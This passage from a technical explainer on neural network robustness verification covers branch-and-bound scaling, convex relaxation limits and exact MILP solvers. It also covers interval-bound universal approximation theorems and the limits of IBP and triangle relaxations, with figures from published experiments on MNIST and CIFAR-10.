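4. With both neurons on, the dog score is x, which is at most 1. This case is certified.
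5. With the second neuron on and the first off, the dog score is y, which is at most 1. This case is certified.

That makes five subproblems. Starting with the first neuron takes seven, because fixing it makes m equal to either x or y but leaves the second neuron unstable. The bound is 3/2 in both cases, so the verifier has to split both halves again.

Adding a pixel adds a neuron to the chain. The true maximum stays at 1, but the bound and the number of subproblems grow.

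| Unstable neurons | Triangle bound | Subproblems, last neuron first | Subproblems, first neuron first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 7 | 15 |
| 20 | 5.73 | 41 | 2,097,151 |

For k neurons, the good splitting order takes 2k + 1 subproblems and the bad one takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Real networks are more complicated than chains, and verifiers have to guess which neuron to split.

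The margin between the scores matters too. If the cat score in the three-pixel example were 1.6, one split would be enough, and if it were 2, the verifier would not need to split. An image that the network classifies by a wide margin can be easy to certify even with many unstable neurons.

Faster hardware helps little when the bounds are too loose to rule out cases early. A verifier that could bound a million subproblems a second would get through about 2²⁹ in ten minutes, enough to try every case for 28 unstable neurons. A computer ten times as fast would let it handle about three more neurons in the same time.

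### How much a better relaxation can do

A tighter initial bound would reduce the need for splitting. By 2019 researchers had proposed many fast relaxations for computing bounds. Salman and colleagues proved that all relaxations that treat each neuron separately have the same limit on how tight their bounds can be, whether they work on the original optimisation problem or its dual. For ReLU networks, this limit is the bound given by the triangle relaxation with every intermediate bound solved to optimality.

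The computation required solving two linear programs for every neuron, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound, and then one for each wrong class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years.

On MNIST, they compared this optimum with a fast approximation, a PGD attack and an exact solver limited to one hour per image. Subtracting their error rates from 100% gives the following accuracies for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns are certified accuracies.

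| Training, radius | PGD attack | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 93.94% | 88.62% | 76.71% | 66.91% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

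For the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, the accuracy certified by the fast relaxation was 55 points below the accuracy under attack. Solving the relaxation to optimality closed fewer than 10 of those points, leaving 82% of the gap. At the two smaller radii, 64% remained. The exact solver did much better, but even with an hour per image, it left 18% of images undecided at 0.1 on a network with only 200 hidden neurons.

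The first two rows also show that the adversarially trained network was much easier to verify than the ordinarily trained one at the same radius. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps by pushing many weights towards zero. In a linear network, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change a score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training acts like a penalty on that sum. The effect seems too weak to make larger networks verifiable.

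Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius they could certify around each of ten test images and compared it with the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. For adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the certified radius was typically 33% smaller with two hidden layers and 64% smaller with nine. This fits the idea that errors compound with depth, but two convolutional networks of different depths had almost the same gap (about 36%), and ten images are too few for a precise comparison.

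The 2019 ceiling applies only to methods that relax each neuron separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxed each neuron together with the weights that feed it, and its fast algorithm beat the strongest one possible under the ceiling. Methods that split neurons into cases also exceed the ceiling. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that even relaxations that handle many neurons jointly cannot be exact for every network.

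### Exact verification of small networks

The exact solver in these experiments came from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their method gives each unstable neuron a switch s that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input v between l and u and output r, the constraints are

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u·s, and r ≤ v − l(1 − s).

When s is 1, these constraints force r to equal v, and when s is 0, they force r to be zero. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the triangle relaxation. A standard optimisation program then branches on the switches. To reduce the number of switches, Tjeng and colleagues first computed fast interval bounds for every neuron and used linear programming only for neurons that still looked unstable.

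Tjeng and colleagues computed the first exact robust accuracies for MNIST classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations and showed how much verification time depends on training. They compared two networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLU neurons, at a radius of 0.1. The first network, trained with a certified method based on a linear-programming relaxation, had 121 unstable neurons per image on average, and the verifier settled every test image in a mean time of 3.5 seconds. The second, trained adversarially with a penalty on large weights, had 546 unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image, with 3% of images still undecided after 20 minutes each. Even on the second network, the solver did not branch for more than half the images, but the hardest 1% each took more than 20,000 subproblems.

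Xiao and colleagues, an overlapping team, then trained networks of the same design to have fewer unstable neurons. They added a term to the training loss for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + l·u).

The product l·u is negative exactly when the neuron's bounds lie on both sides of zero, and the term is then larger. They also tried simpler measures, adding each one to those before it. Their results on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 were:

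| Training | Unstable neurons | Mean solving time | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 95.04% | 19.00% |
| + penalty on weights | 505 | 22 s | 95.25% | 82.17% |
| + removing tiny weights | 503 | 12 s | 95.38% | 89.13% |
| + removing rarely switching neurons | 278 | 6.4 s | 95.12% | 91.58% |
| + stability term | 101 | 0.5 s | 95.13% | 94.33% |

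The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of an hour each, while the others cover the full test set at two minutes per image. Accuracy under PGD hardly changes from row to row, but certified accuracy rises from 19% to 94%. Ordinary accuracy falls by about half a point, from 99.17% to 98.68%.

Training for stability lowers accuracy more on photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the stability term cut the number of unstable neurons from 666 to 54 and raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. But it also lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under PGD from 31.28% to 26.78%. Xiao and colleagues thought a robust CIFAR-10 classifier might need more unstable neurons.

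Larger networks also benefited less from the stability term. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a larger network trained with the term had 93.25% accuracy under PGD, slightly higher than the smaller network's 92.05%. But its certified accuracy was 59.60%, well below the smaller network's 80.68%. Making a network larger can therefore improve its robustness under attack while lowering its certified accuracy. This makes it harder for certified networks to gain from the scale that helps the leading models on RobustBench.

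Verification difficulty depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 neurons, of which 1,906 were unstable on average. The solver still took only 15 seconds per image and timed out on 0.31% of images. This network came from certified training, and quickly computed bounds ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes before the search began. Its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 27%.

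### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Today's leading verifiers, of which α,β-CROWN is the best known, run branch and bound on graphics processors and compute fast linear bounds instead of solving a linear program for each case. For an unstable neuron, α,β-CROWN can use any lower bound of the form ReLU(v) ≥ αv with α between 0 and 1, and it adjusts these slopes to tighten the final bound. It uses a second set of variables, β, to include the conditions from each split in the same calculation. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra constraints that tighten the relaxation further. A technique added in 2025 eliminates parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. Its developers say it can more than halve the running time on some problems from control theory.

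α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and five other tools, as reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This ranking says little about how much of the problem remains unsolved. The 2025 rules scaled each score to the best tool's result, so a tool could earn full marks on a benchmark while leaving many cases undecided. The rules also capped the combined time limits for each benchmark at six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes per image for a set of 100.

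In De Palma's comparison of teachers and students, branch and bound left few images undecided on the certified students at both CIFAR-10 radii, but it could certify almost none on the adversarially trained teachers. De Palma concludes that verifiers still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite steady progress in the algorithms. The leading RobustBench models are also adversarially trained and are far larger than CNN7, so there is little reason to expect verifiers to do better on them.

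### Are the surviving images truly robust?

Exact results on small networks offer a partial check on whether images that survive attack but have no proof are robust. Tjeng and colleagues verified an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, adversarially trained with a penalty on weights. At a radius of 0.1, 90.97% of test images survived PGD, but an earlier incomplete verifier had certified only 84.59%, which left 6.4 points undecided. The exact solver settled every image and put the true robust accuracy at 90.26%. So 5.7 of the 6.4 undecided points were robust images that the earlier verifier had failed to certify, and the other 0.7 were images for which PGD had missed an attack.

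Xiao and colleagues also used adversarial training, with the stability term added, and the verifier left few of their images undecided. Their networks allow a similar calculation at larger radii and on photographs. The lower figure in the last column below is the certified accuracy divided by the accuracy under PGD. The higher figure also counts undecided images as robust.

| Dataset, radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Share of survivors that are robust |
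|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.13% | 94.33% | 99% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 93.14% | 89.79% | 96–97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.05% | 80.68% | 88–89% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.92% | 45.93% | 92–96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.78% | 20.27% | 76–85% |

Most survivors are robust in every row, but the robust share falls as the radius grows. Tjeng and colleagues saw the same pattern on networks from certified training. PGD overstated robust accuracy by 0.3 points at a radius of 0.1 and by almost 10 points at 0.4. It was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the ball.

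These figures may be too pessimistic for current evaluations, because the attack was a 40-step PGD, and AutoAttack would probably have found some of the adversarial examples it missed. The figures may also be too optimistic, because all of these networks had been made easier to verify. Images for which a verifier can't prove or disprove robustness on an ordinary adversarially trained network could be less robust than the ones it can resolve on these networks.

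Another experiment by Tjeng and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it starts from a network that was hard to verify. The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues describe its training as certified, while Salman and colleagues describe it as adversarial. At a radius of 0.1, the solver certified 69.19% of images and left 16% undecided. Tjeng and colleagues then set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.04 points and the share of images with a known adversarial example rose only from 14.36% to 15.03%, but certified accuracy rose to 81.74%. If the two networks behave almost alike, as these figures suggest, the original network was robust on most of the images the solver had left undecided.

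The evidence therefore suggests that most undecided images at small radii are robust but unproved. The evidence is much weaker at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the only nearly complete answer comes from a small network with 40% ordinary accuracy. On that network, between 15% and 24% of the images that survived PGD were vulnerable or might have been. The true robust accuracy of De Palma's teacher at that radius is still unknown.

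## Can a network be both accurate and certifiable with interval bounds?

Two networks can calculate the same scores in different ways, and a verifier may compute different bounds for each. So instead of verifying an adversarially trained network, one could look for a second network that classifies images almost identically but has tight bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that such a network always exists, even when the verifier is IBP.

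### The theorem

Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For any box B of inputs in this set, let l and u be the lowest and highest values of f on B. Baader and colleagues proved that for every error δ > 0 there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP(n, B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where IBP(n, B) is the output interval that IBP computes for n. The interval therefore extends at most δ beyond the true range of f at either end, and falls short of it by at most δ. One network has to achieve this for all boxes at once.

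In the two-pixel example, the dog score max(x, y) had a true maximum of 1 but an IBP bound of 2, above the cat score of 1.2. With δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees another network for the dog score whose IBP bound is at most 1.1, so IBP can certify the image. No finite ReLU network has exact IBP bounds for max(x, y) on every box, but for any δ above zero, some network has bounds within δ of the exact ones.

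For a classifier with many classes, we apply the theorem to each class's lead over the best of the other classes. Raw scores are not enough, because a classifier can be robust at an image even if the correct class's lowest score in the ball is below another class's highest score, since the two extremes may occur at different points. If the classifier is robust at an image, the correct class's lead is positive throughout the ball and every other lead is negative, so a small enough δ keeps the correct class's interval above zero and the others below it. For any trained network and any finite test set, there is therefore a second network that is just as accurate and that IBP can certify wherever a complete verifier with unlimited time could certify the first.

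### Why ordinary universal approximation is not enough

The classical universal approximation theorem guarantees that a neural network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function at every single point. This is the special case of the new theorem in which each box has shrunk to a point. It gives no control over IBP bounds on larger boxes. Consider the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Both of these networks compute it exactly:

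p(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x)

q(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

The function equals 1 everywhere on the box [−1, 0]. For p, IBP bounds the two terms by [1, 2] and [0, 1], so it bounds their difference by [0, 2]. For q, the inner ReLU is always 0 and IBP returns exactly 1.

A finer approximation can make the bounds worse. For example, a function might rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, stay at 1 until x = 2, and fall linearly to 0 at x = 3. A conventional approximation adds up narrow triangular bumps, one centered at each grid point, with a height equal to the function's value there. With a grid spacing of ¼, the sum reproduces the function exactly. But on the flat top, from 1 to 2, five of these bumps each range between 0 and 1, so IBP returns [0, 5] even if it bounds every bump exactly. Halving the spacing widens the interval to [0, 9].

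### The construction

Baader and colleagues avoid this by building the function from horizontal slices. For the hill with δ = ½, the steps are:

1. Cut the range of the function into slices of height δ/2. The hill has four slices, each ¼ high.
2. Choose a grid fine enough that the function changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. A spacing of ¼ is enough here.
3. For each slice, find where the function is at least δ/2 above the slice's top. From the bottom slice up, this gives the intervals [½, 2½], [¾, 2¼] and [1, 2], and nothing for the top slice.
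4. For each of these intervals, build a flat-topped bump that equals 1 on the interval and drops to 0 before the next grid point.
5. Multiply each bump by δ/2 and add them up.

In theory, the result is a pyramid of three steps, at heights ¼, ½ and ¾, that fits under the hill. It is never more than 7/16 below the hill, which is within the allowed error of ½.

The bump for an interval [a, b] is

ReLU(min(clip(16(x − a) + 1), clip(16(b − x) + 1))),

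where clip(v) = 1 − ReLU(1 − v) cuts off everything above 1. The factor of 16 makes the sides steep enough to reach 0 within a quarter of a grid step. The minimum is itself a small ReLU network:

min(v, w) = ½[ReLU(v + w) − ReLU(−v − w) − ReLU(v − w) − ReLU(w − v)].

IBP bounds the minimum loosely. If v and w can each take any value from 0 to 1, it returns [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. The outer ReLU then removes the negative half, so the bump's interval stays within [0, 1]. The interval is [1, 1] for a box inside [a, b] and [0, 0] for a box beyond the neighbouring grid points.

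The table compares the two approximations of the hill, assuming that IBP bounds each triangular bump exactly.

| Box | True range | IBP, triangular bumps | IBP, slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 1 | [0, 5] | ¾ |
| [0, ½] | [0, ½] | [0, ¾] | [0, ¼] |
| [0, 3] | [0, 1] | [0, 8] | [0, ¾] |

Slicing keeps the interval bounds tight because each slice can add at most δ/2 to the width of the interval. On a given box, the slices well below the function's range are fully on and those well above it are fully off, and IBP computes both exactly. A slice in the middle of the range is on at some points of the box and off at others, so [0, 1] is the correct interval. Only about two slices at each end of the range can have the wrong interval, so the total error is at most δ at each end.

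With several inputs, the region where the function is high may have any shape. The construction places a bump on every grid box needed to cover the input boxes inside the region, adds the bumps and clips the sum at 1. Each input box has to fit entirely under a single bump, so the construction can't use fewer bumps by tiling the region with a few boxes. If one bump covered the left half of an input box and another covered the right half, IBP would give each bump the interval [0, 1], and the lower bound of their sum would be 0 even though one of them is always on.

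### Other activation functions

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to a large class of activation functions called squashable. An activation function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at different finite values on the left and right, as the sigmoid and tanh do, or if adding, scaling and composing copies of it can produce such a function. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 up to x = −1 and 1 from x = 0 onwards. The same formula works when ReLU is replaced by softplus or ELU, two of its smoother relatives.

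Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number makes the function a near-perfect step. The difference between two steps marks an interval, and applying another step to the sum of these differences over all inputs marks a box. The rest of the proof follows Baader and colleagues, with slices of height δ/3 instead of δ/2 because a sigmoid never quite reaches its limits. The bumps are also simpler, since a ReLU bump for m inputs takes 4m + 2 neurons instead of the original 10m − 3.

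Both theorems also cover relaxations that are always at least as tight as IBP.

### The complexity of finding such a network

Both constructions can need a number of bumps that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues asked whether an efficient construction is possible, and answered by studying a simpler problem, range approximation. The input is a network f with squashable activations that maps m numbers between 0 and 1 to one number between 0 and 1. Let l and u be its minimum and maximum over all inputs. The task is to find numbers a ≤ b such that

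[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ [a, b] ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

This concerns only one box, the whole input space, and the answer can come from any method. The difficulty depends on δ:

- If δ ≥ ½, the problem is trivial, because a = b = ½ is always a correct answer.
- If δ < ½, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard.
- If δ < ½, the network runs in polynomial time and the inputs have finite precision, the problem is "Δ₂-intermediate". It is at least as hard as every problem in NP and coNP, and it lies within the class that Wang and colleagues call Δ₂.

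They define Δ₂ as the intersection of Σ₂ and Π₂, the classes one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy. (Textbooks usually give the name Δ₂ to a possibly smaller class, the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can query an NP solver.)

The proof of NP-hardness turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables to hold. Deciding whether any assignment satisfies all the clauses is 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The network has one input per variable, and its maximum is above ½ + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most ½ − δ if it is not. Approximating the maximum to within δ therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable. A similar encoding proves coNP-hardness.

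Unless P = NP, no efficient method can convert every network into one whose IBP bounds are within δ < ½ of the original's true range. Such a method would solve range approximation, which is NP-hard, by running IBP once on the new network. Starting from a network that is already accurate and robust does not help.

This rules out a fast general conversion but not the existence of small certifiable networks. We can also get a limit on size by extending the encoding with one input for every possible clause, which switches that clause on or off. A single polynomial-size network then represents every formula with m variables, and each formula corresponds to a box in which the switches are fixed and the variables are free. If a polynomial-size network computing the same function had IBP bounds within δ of the true range on all these boxes, it would give a polynomial-size circuit for 3SAT. Complexity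 theorists think it very unlikely that such circuits exist for every m. Some functions that small networks can compute therefore almost certainly need networks of more than polynomial size before their interval bounds become tight. These functions encode logic problems, though, and image classifiers may be much easier.

### Rounded arithmetic

These theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that rounding breaks the earlier proofs. In single precision, for example, 1 + 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ both round to 1, so the network for min(v, w) gives the minimum of 1 and 10⁻¹⁰ as 0 instead of 10⁻¹⁰. The construction by Wang and colleagues multiplies by numbers that may be too large for the computer to represent.

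Hwang and colleagues proved a stronger result with a different network. For any real function, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds exactly equal the minimum and maximum of the function, once its values are rounded to the nearest floating-point numbers. This holds on every box of inputs between −1 and 1, so the error δ is zero. Exact bounds are possible here because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, and so only finitely many boxes. Over the real numbers, they are unattainable even for some simple functions.

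The theorem covers most common activation functions, including ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh. It even holds for the identity, σ(x) = x. In real arithmetic, a network with this activation can compute only affine functions, but rounding errors make a floating-point network nonlinear enough to represent any function.

The intervals in this theorem enclose the outputs of the rounded computation, so a certificate applies to the network as it runs. This holds only if the computer adds numbers from left to right and rounds every activation correctly, but graphics processors often add in other orders. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions, but only for a weaker property, the ability to produce the right output at each individual input. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in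 the proof assistant Lean, includes a machine-checked proof that interval bounds are sound for a small class of ReLU networks, but not a proof of the full theorem on exact bounds.

### How large the networks are

None of the constructions is practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Even a grid with two points per input, 0 and 1, allows three intervals per input (the point 0, the point 1 and everything between them). That gives 3³⁰⁷² possible boxes, or more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵. The construction need not use all of them, but a useful grid would be much finer. For a function of limited steepness, halving δ halves the grid spacing, which multiplies the number of possible intervals per input by about 4 and the number of possible boxes by about that factor for every input.

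The floating-point construction also requires an extremely large network. For each output level, it builds a separate subnetwork for every box on which the function reaches that level. Even with a single input, where the boxes are intervals, the about 2.1 billion single-precision numbers between −1 and 1 form about 2 × 10¹⁸ of them.

Certifying a fixed set of images takes far fewer neurons, because one bump around each image's perturbation ball is enough. The score for each class is the sum of the bumps around that class's images. If the balls of differently labelled images are some distance apart, IBP certifies every image. With 4m + 2 neurons per bump, certifying the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take about 600 million neurons. This network would be useless on new images, since it gives every class a score of zero outside the bumps.

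Baader and colleagues conclude that if training fails to find an accurate, certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. The memorising network suggests that training could also succeed completely on the training images and still produce a network with low certified accuracy on test images. The theorem covers test images too, but only if the function being approximated already classifies them well.

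### Whether the target must be robust

The approximation theorems hold for any continuous target, robust or not, but the approximating network can be certified only where the target is robust. If the target changes its label somewhere in the ball around an image, the interval for an accurate approximation will include both labels, and IBP, correctly, will not certify the image.

For this reason, Wang and colleagues assume in their theorem on certified networks that a robust classifier exists. The two-class version requires a continuous function that stays strictly on one side of the decision threshold throughout the ball around each image in a chosen set. Given such a function, there is a network that agrees with it on the set and that IBP certifies on every image in the set. Hwang and colleagues make the same kind of assumption for their floating-point version.

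Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists for a given task is a separate question. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best evidence is the leading RobustBench model's 73.71% accuracy under attack. If the model is truly robust on most of the images it still classifies correctly under attack, a network exists that IBP could certify on almost as many, far above the best certified accuracy so far, 40.39%. But if attacks have missed many adversarial examples, the certified accuracy that the theorem guarantees is correspondingly lower.

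### Whether training can find them

The networks in these proofs are built by hand, so the proofs give no reason to expect gradient descent to find similar ones. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proved a first guarantee for training itself. It covers a two-class problem and a ReLU network with one hidden layer, where only that layer's weights are trained, using the IBP loss and infinitely small steps. If ε is small enough and the layer is wide enough, training very probably reaches a state where IBP certifies every training image.

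The proof only covers radii ε far smaller than any used in practice. It requires ε to shrink at least as fast as 1/(d^2.5 n³), where d is the number of pixels and n is the number of training images. Above this limit, the proof gives no guarantee for any width, whereas for ordinary training (ε = 0) a wide enough layer is always sufficient.

Wang, Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained networks of this type to tell handwritten twos from fives. At ε = 0.04, the certified training error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted on their graphics card. At larger values of ε, training got stuck at random guessing, with an error near 50%.

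The set-up partly explains these failures. The networks were trained at a constant ε, whereas practical methods usually start at zero and raise it gradually. Deeper networks have since reached 93.98% certified accuracy on all ten digits at ε = 0.3. The constructions that guarantee tight bounds also use several layers, so a network with a single hidden layer may have been unable to represent a solution at any width. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the optimiser failed to find a solution or the network couldn't represent one.

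## Which functions can convex relaxations not bound exactly?

Interval bounds can come within any chosen error δ of a function's true range, but for some functions no finite network makes them exact. Tighter relaxations have the same problem with other functions.

A network encodes a function f if it outputs f(x) at every input x in the function's domain. A relaxation gives a precise analysis of the network if its lower and upper bounds equal the network's true minimum and maximum on every input box. Baader and colleagues ask which continuous piecewise-linear functions, the only kind that a ReLU network can compute, have at least one encoding for which a convex relaxation gives a precise analysis.

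### Interval bounds for functions of one variable

One function that IBP can bound exactly is a step built from two nested ReLUs:

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

The function s equals 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0, and the outer one cuts off everything above 1. On the box [−1, ½], the interval is [0, ½] for the inner ReLU, [½, 1] for the outer one, and [0, ½] for s, which is the true range of s.

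Any increasing piecewise-linear function on an interval is a constant plus a sum of such steps. On any box, every step is lowest at the left end and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' intervals gives the exact range of the sum. IBP can therefore be exact for every such function, and for every decreasing one after a change of sign.

The absolute value |x| is harder because it falls and then rises. Its usual encoding is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On [−1, 1], each term has the interval [0, 1], so IBP returns [0, 2] instead of [0, 1]. IBP does not track that the two terms reach 1 at opposite ends of the box.

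One more ReLU repairs the bound on this box:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)).

This network still equals |x| for every x between −1 and 1, but its extra neuron caps the output at 1, so IBP returns the exact range, [0, 1], on the box [−1, 1]. On the smaller box [−½, ½], IBP still returns [0, 1], although the true range is [0, ½].

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no network encoding of |x| has exact IBP bounds on every box. Its theorem states that if a network outputs the same value v at several inputs, then strictly inside the smallest box containing those inputs there is another box whose IBP interval contains v. Since |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1, some box strictly between those points has an IBP interval that contains 1, although |x| is below 1 everywhere on that box.

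The proof works through the network one operation at a time, and addition shows where the error comes from. The usual encoding of |x| adds two terms, which are (0, 1) at x = −1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Their midpoint, (½, ½), also adds up to 1. No input produces that pair, but IBP can't rule it out even on [−½, ½], because each term can reach ½ there. In a longer network, the proof traces such a midpoint back through the earlier layers and always arrives at a box strictly smaller than the original.

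Mirman and colleagues attribute the loss to non-invertibility, meaning that different inputs share an output. However, a flat stretch does not cause error. The step function is 0 at infinitely many inputs, and IBP bounds it exactly. The error arises when a function leaves a value and later returns to it. A continuous function of one variable avoids this exactly when it is monotone, meaning that it never increases in one place and decreases in another. Among functions of one variable, precise interval analysis is therefore possible only for monotone ones.

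### Classifying points on a line

Mirman and colleagues apply their theorem to a classifier whose score should be positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so their perturbation balls touch when the radius reaches 1. A robust classifier is easy to find for any smaller radius, since 1 − |x| has the right sign throughout all three balls.

Suppose IBP could also certify some network at all of those radii. The network's score would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be zero at −1 and 1. By the theorem, IBP's interval for some box strictly between those two points contains 0. The interval for any ball around 0 that contains this box also contains 0, so IBP fails at some radius below 1.

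The failing radius depends on the network and can be as close to 1 as we like. For any fixed radius r below 1, let t(x) be a step that stays at 0 up to x = r and climbs to 1 at x = 2 − r. The network

1 − 2t(x) − 2t(−x)

needs only four ReLUs. Both steps are flat on all three balls, so IBP computes the scores exactly: 1 around the middle point and −1 around the outer two. At r = 0.99 the steps have to climb with a slope of 50, and the slope grows without limit as r approaches 1. The theorem thus rules out a single network that works at every radius up to the point where the balls touch, but not a network for a given radius.

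The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points 2 apart on a line, give them alternating labels and require a score of exactly 1 or −1 at each. For any radius α up to 1, they prove that IBP cannot certify any one-hidden-layer ReLU network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points. The result covers nine or more points at a radius of ½, and 25 or more at a radius of 0.1. Such networks can still be robust at these points, even though IBP cannot prove it.

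This happens because a single hidden layer has no second ReLU to cut off what the first has added. The score must change direction at almost every point, and each change needs a neuron. Once a neuron switches on, it adds its slope at every input further along the line. Another neuron can cancel that slope in the output, but IBP adds the sizes of the slopes and ignores their signs. The intervals therefore widen as the row of points grows, until the interval for a point near one end contains zero.

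A second hidden layer removes this limit for any fixed radius below 1. One step in each gap between neighbouring points is enough, because every step is flat on every ball. This makes it more plausible that lack of depth caused the high certified error of the one-hidden-layer networks that Wang, Shi and colleagues trained on handwritten twos and fives. But the theorem is about points on a line, so it does not establish the cause of the error on images.

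### Tighter relaxations of functions of one variable

Relaxations that track how a bound depends on the input can bound |x| exactly. DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, gives each unstable neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound. The upper bound is the same as in the triangle relaxation. The lower bound is either 0 or the neuron's input v, and Baader and colleagues study two versions, one that always uses 0 and one that always uses v.

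For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the upper bounds on the two terms are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1 because the x terms cancel. With a lower bound of 0 for both neurons, DeepPoly returns [0, 1], the true range.

The choice of encoding still matters. The network 2ReLU(x) − x also computes |x|, but if DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower bound for the ReLU, it can only prove that the output is at least −x, which can be as low as −1. The triangle relaxation uses both lower bounds, 0 and x, at once, so it proves that the output is at least −x and at least x, and therefore cannot be negative.

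Baader and colleagues show that this difference grows quickly. They encode a convex function with one ReLU at each kink, plus a linear term if needed, and each ReLU can open to the left or to the right. With ten kinks there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 encodings, and the triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. DeepPoly with the lower bound 0 is exact only if every ReLU opens away from the function's minimum, which is true of one encoding. DeepPoly with the lower bound v can express the same functions if v + ReLU(−v) replaces every ReLU(v).

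Convex relaxations may not give exact bounds for non-convex functions when one neuron's output is subtracted from another's. An extreme case is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Mao and colleagues use it in their work on multi-neuron relaxations. On [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation bounds the two neurons separately, so at x = 0 one can be ½ while the other is 0, and the interval for their difference is [−½, ½]. A relaxation that bounds both neurons jointly includes the constraint that they are equal, so it returns 0.

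A multi-neuron relaxation can exactly bound any piecewise-linear function of one variable. A network with one hidden layer can encode the function, and the relaxation takes the convex hull of that layer's graph, which is the smallest convex set containing every input together with the neuron values it produces. The output is a linear function of those values, and a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set as on its convex hull.

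The table shows whether some encoding has a precise analysis. All functions are piecewise linear.

| Relaxation | Monotone, one variable | Convex, one variable | Any function of one variable | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Why no network has exact triangle bounds for max(x, y)

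Even the triangle relaxation cannot exactly bound a function of two variables as simple as their maximum. This function is convex, and because it increases with each variable, its values at the lowest and highest corners of a box give its exact range there. The usual encoding, y + ReLU(x − y), has a triangle bound above the true maximum, and Baader and colleagues proved that every other finite encoding also fails on some box.

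The proof starts by assuming that some finite ReLU network encodes max(x, y) with a precise triangle analysis.

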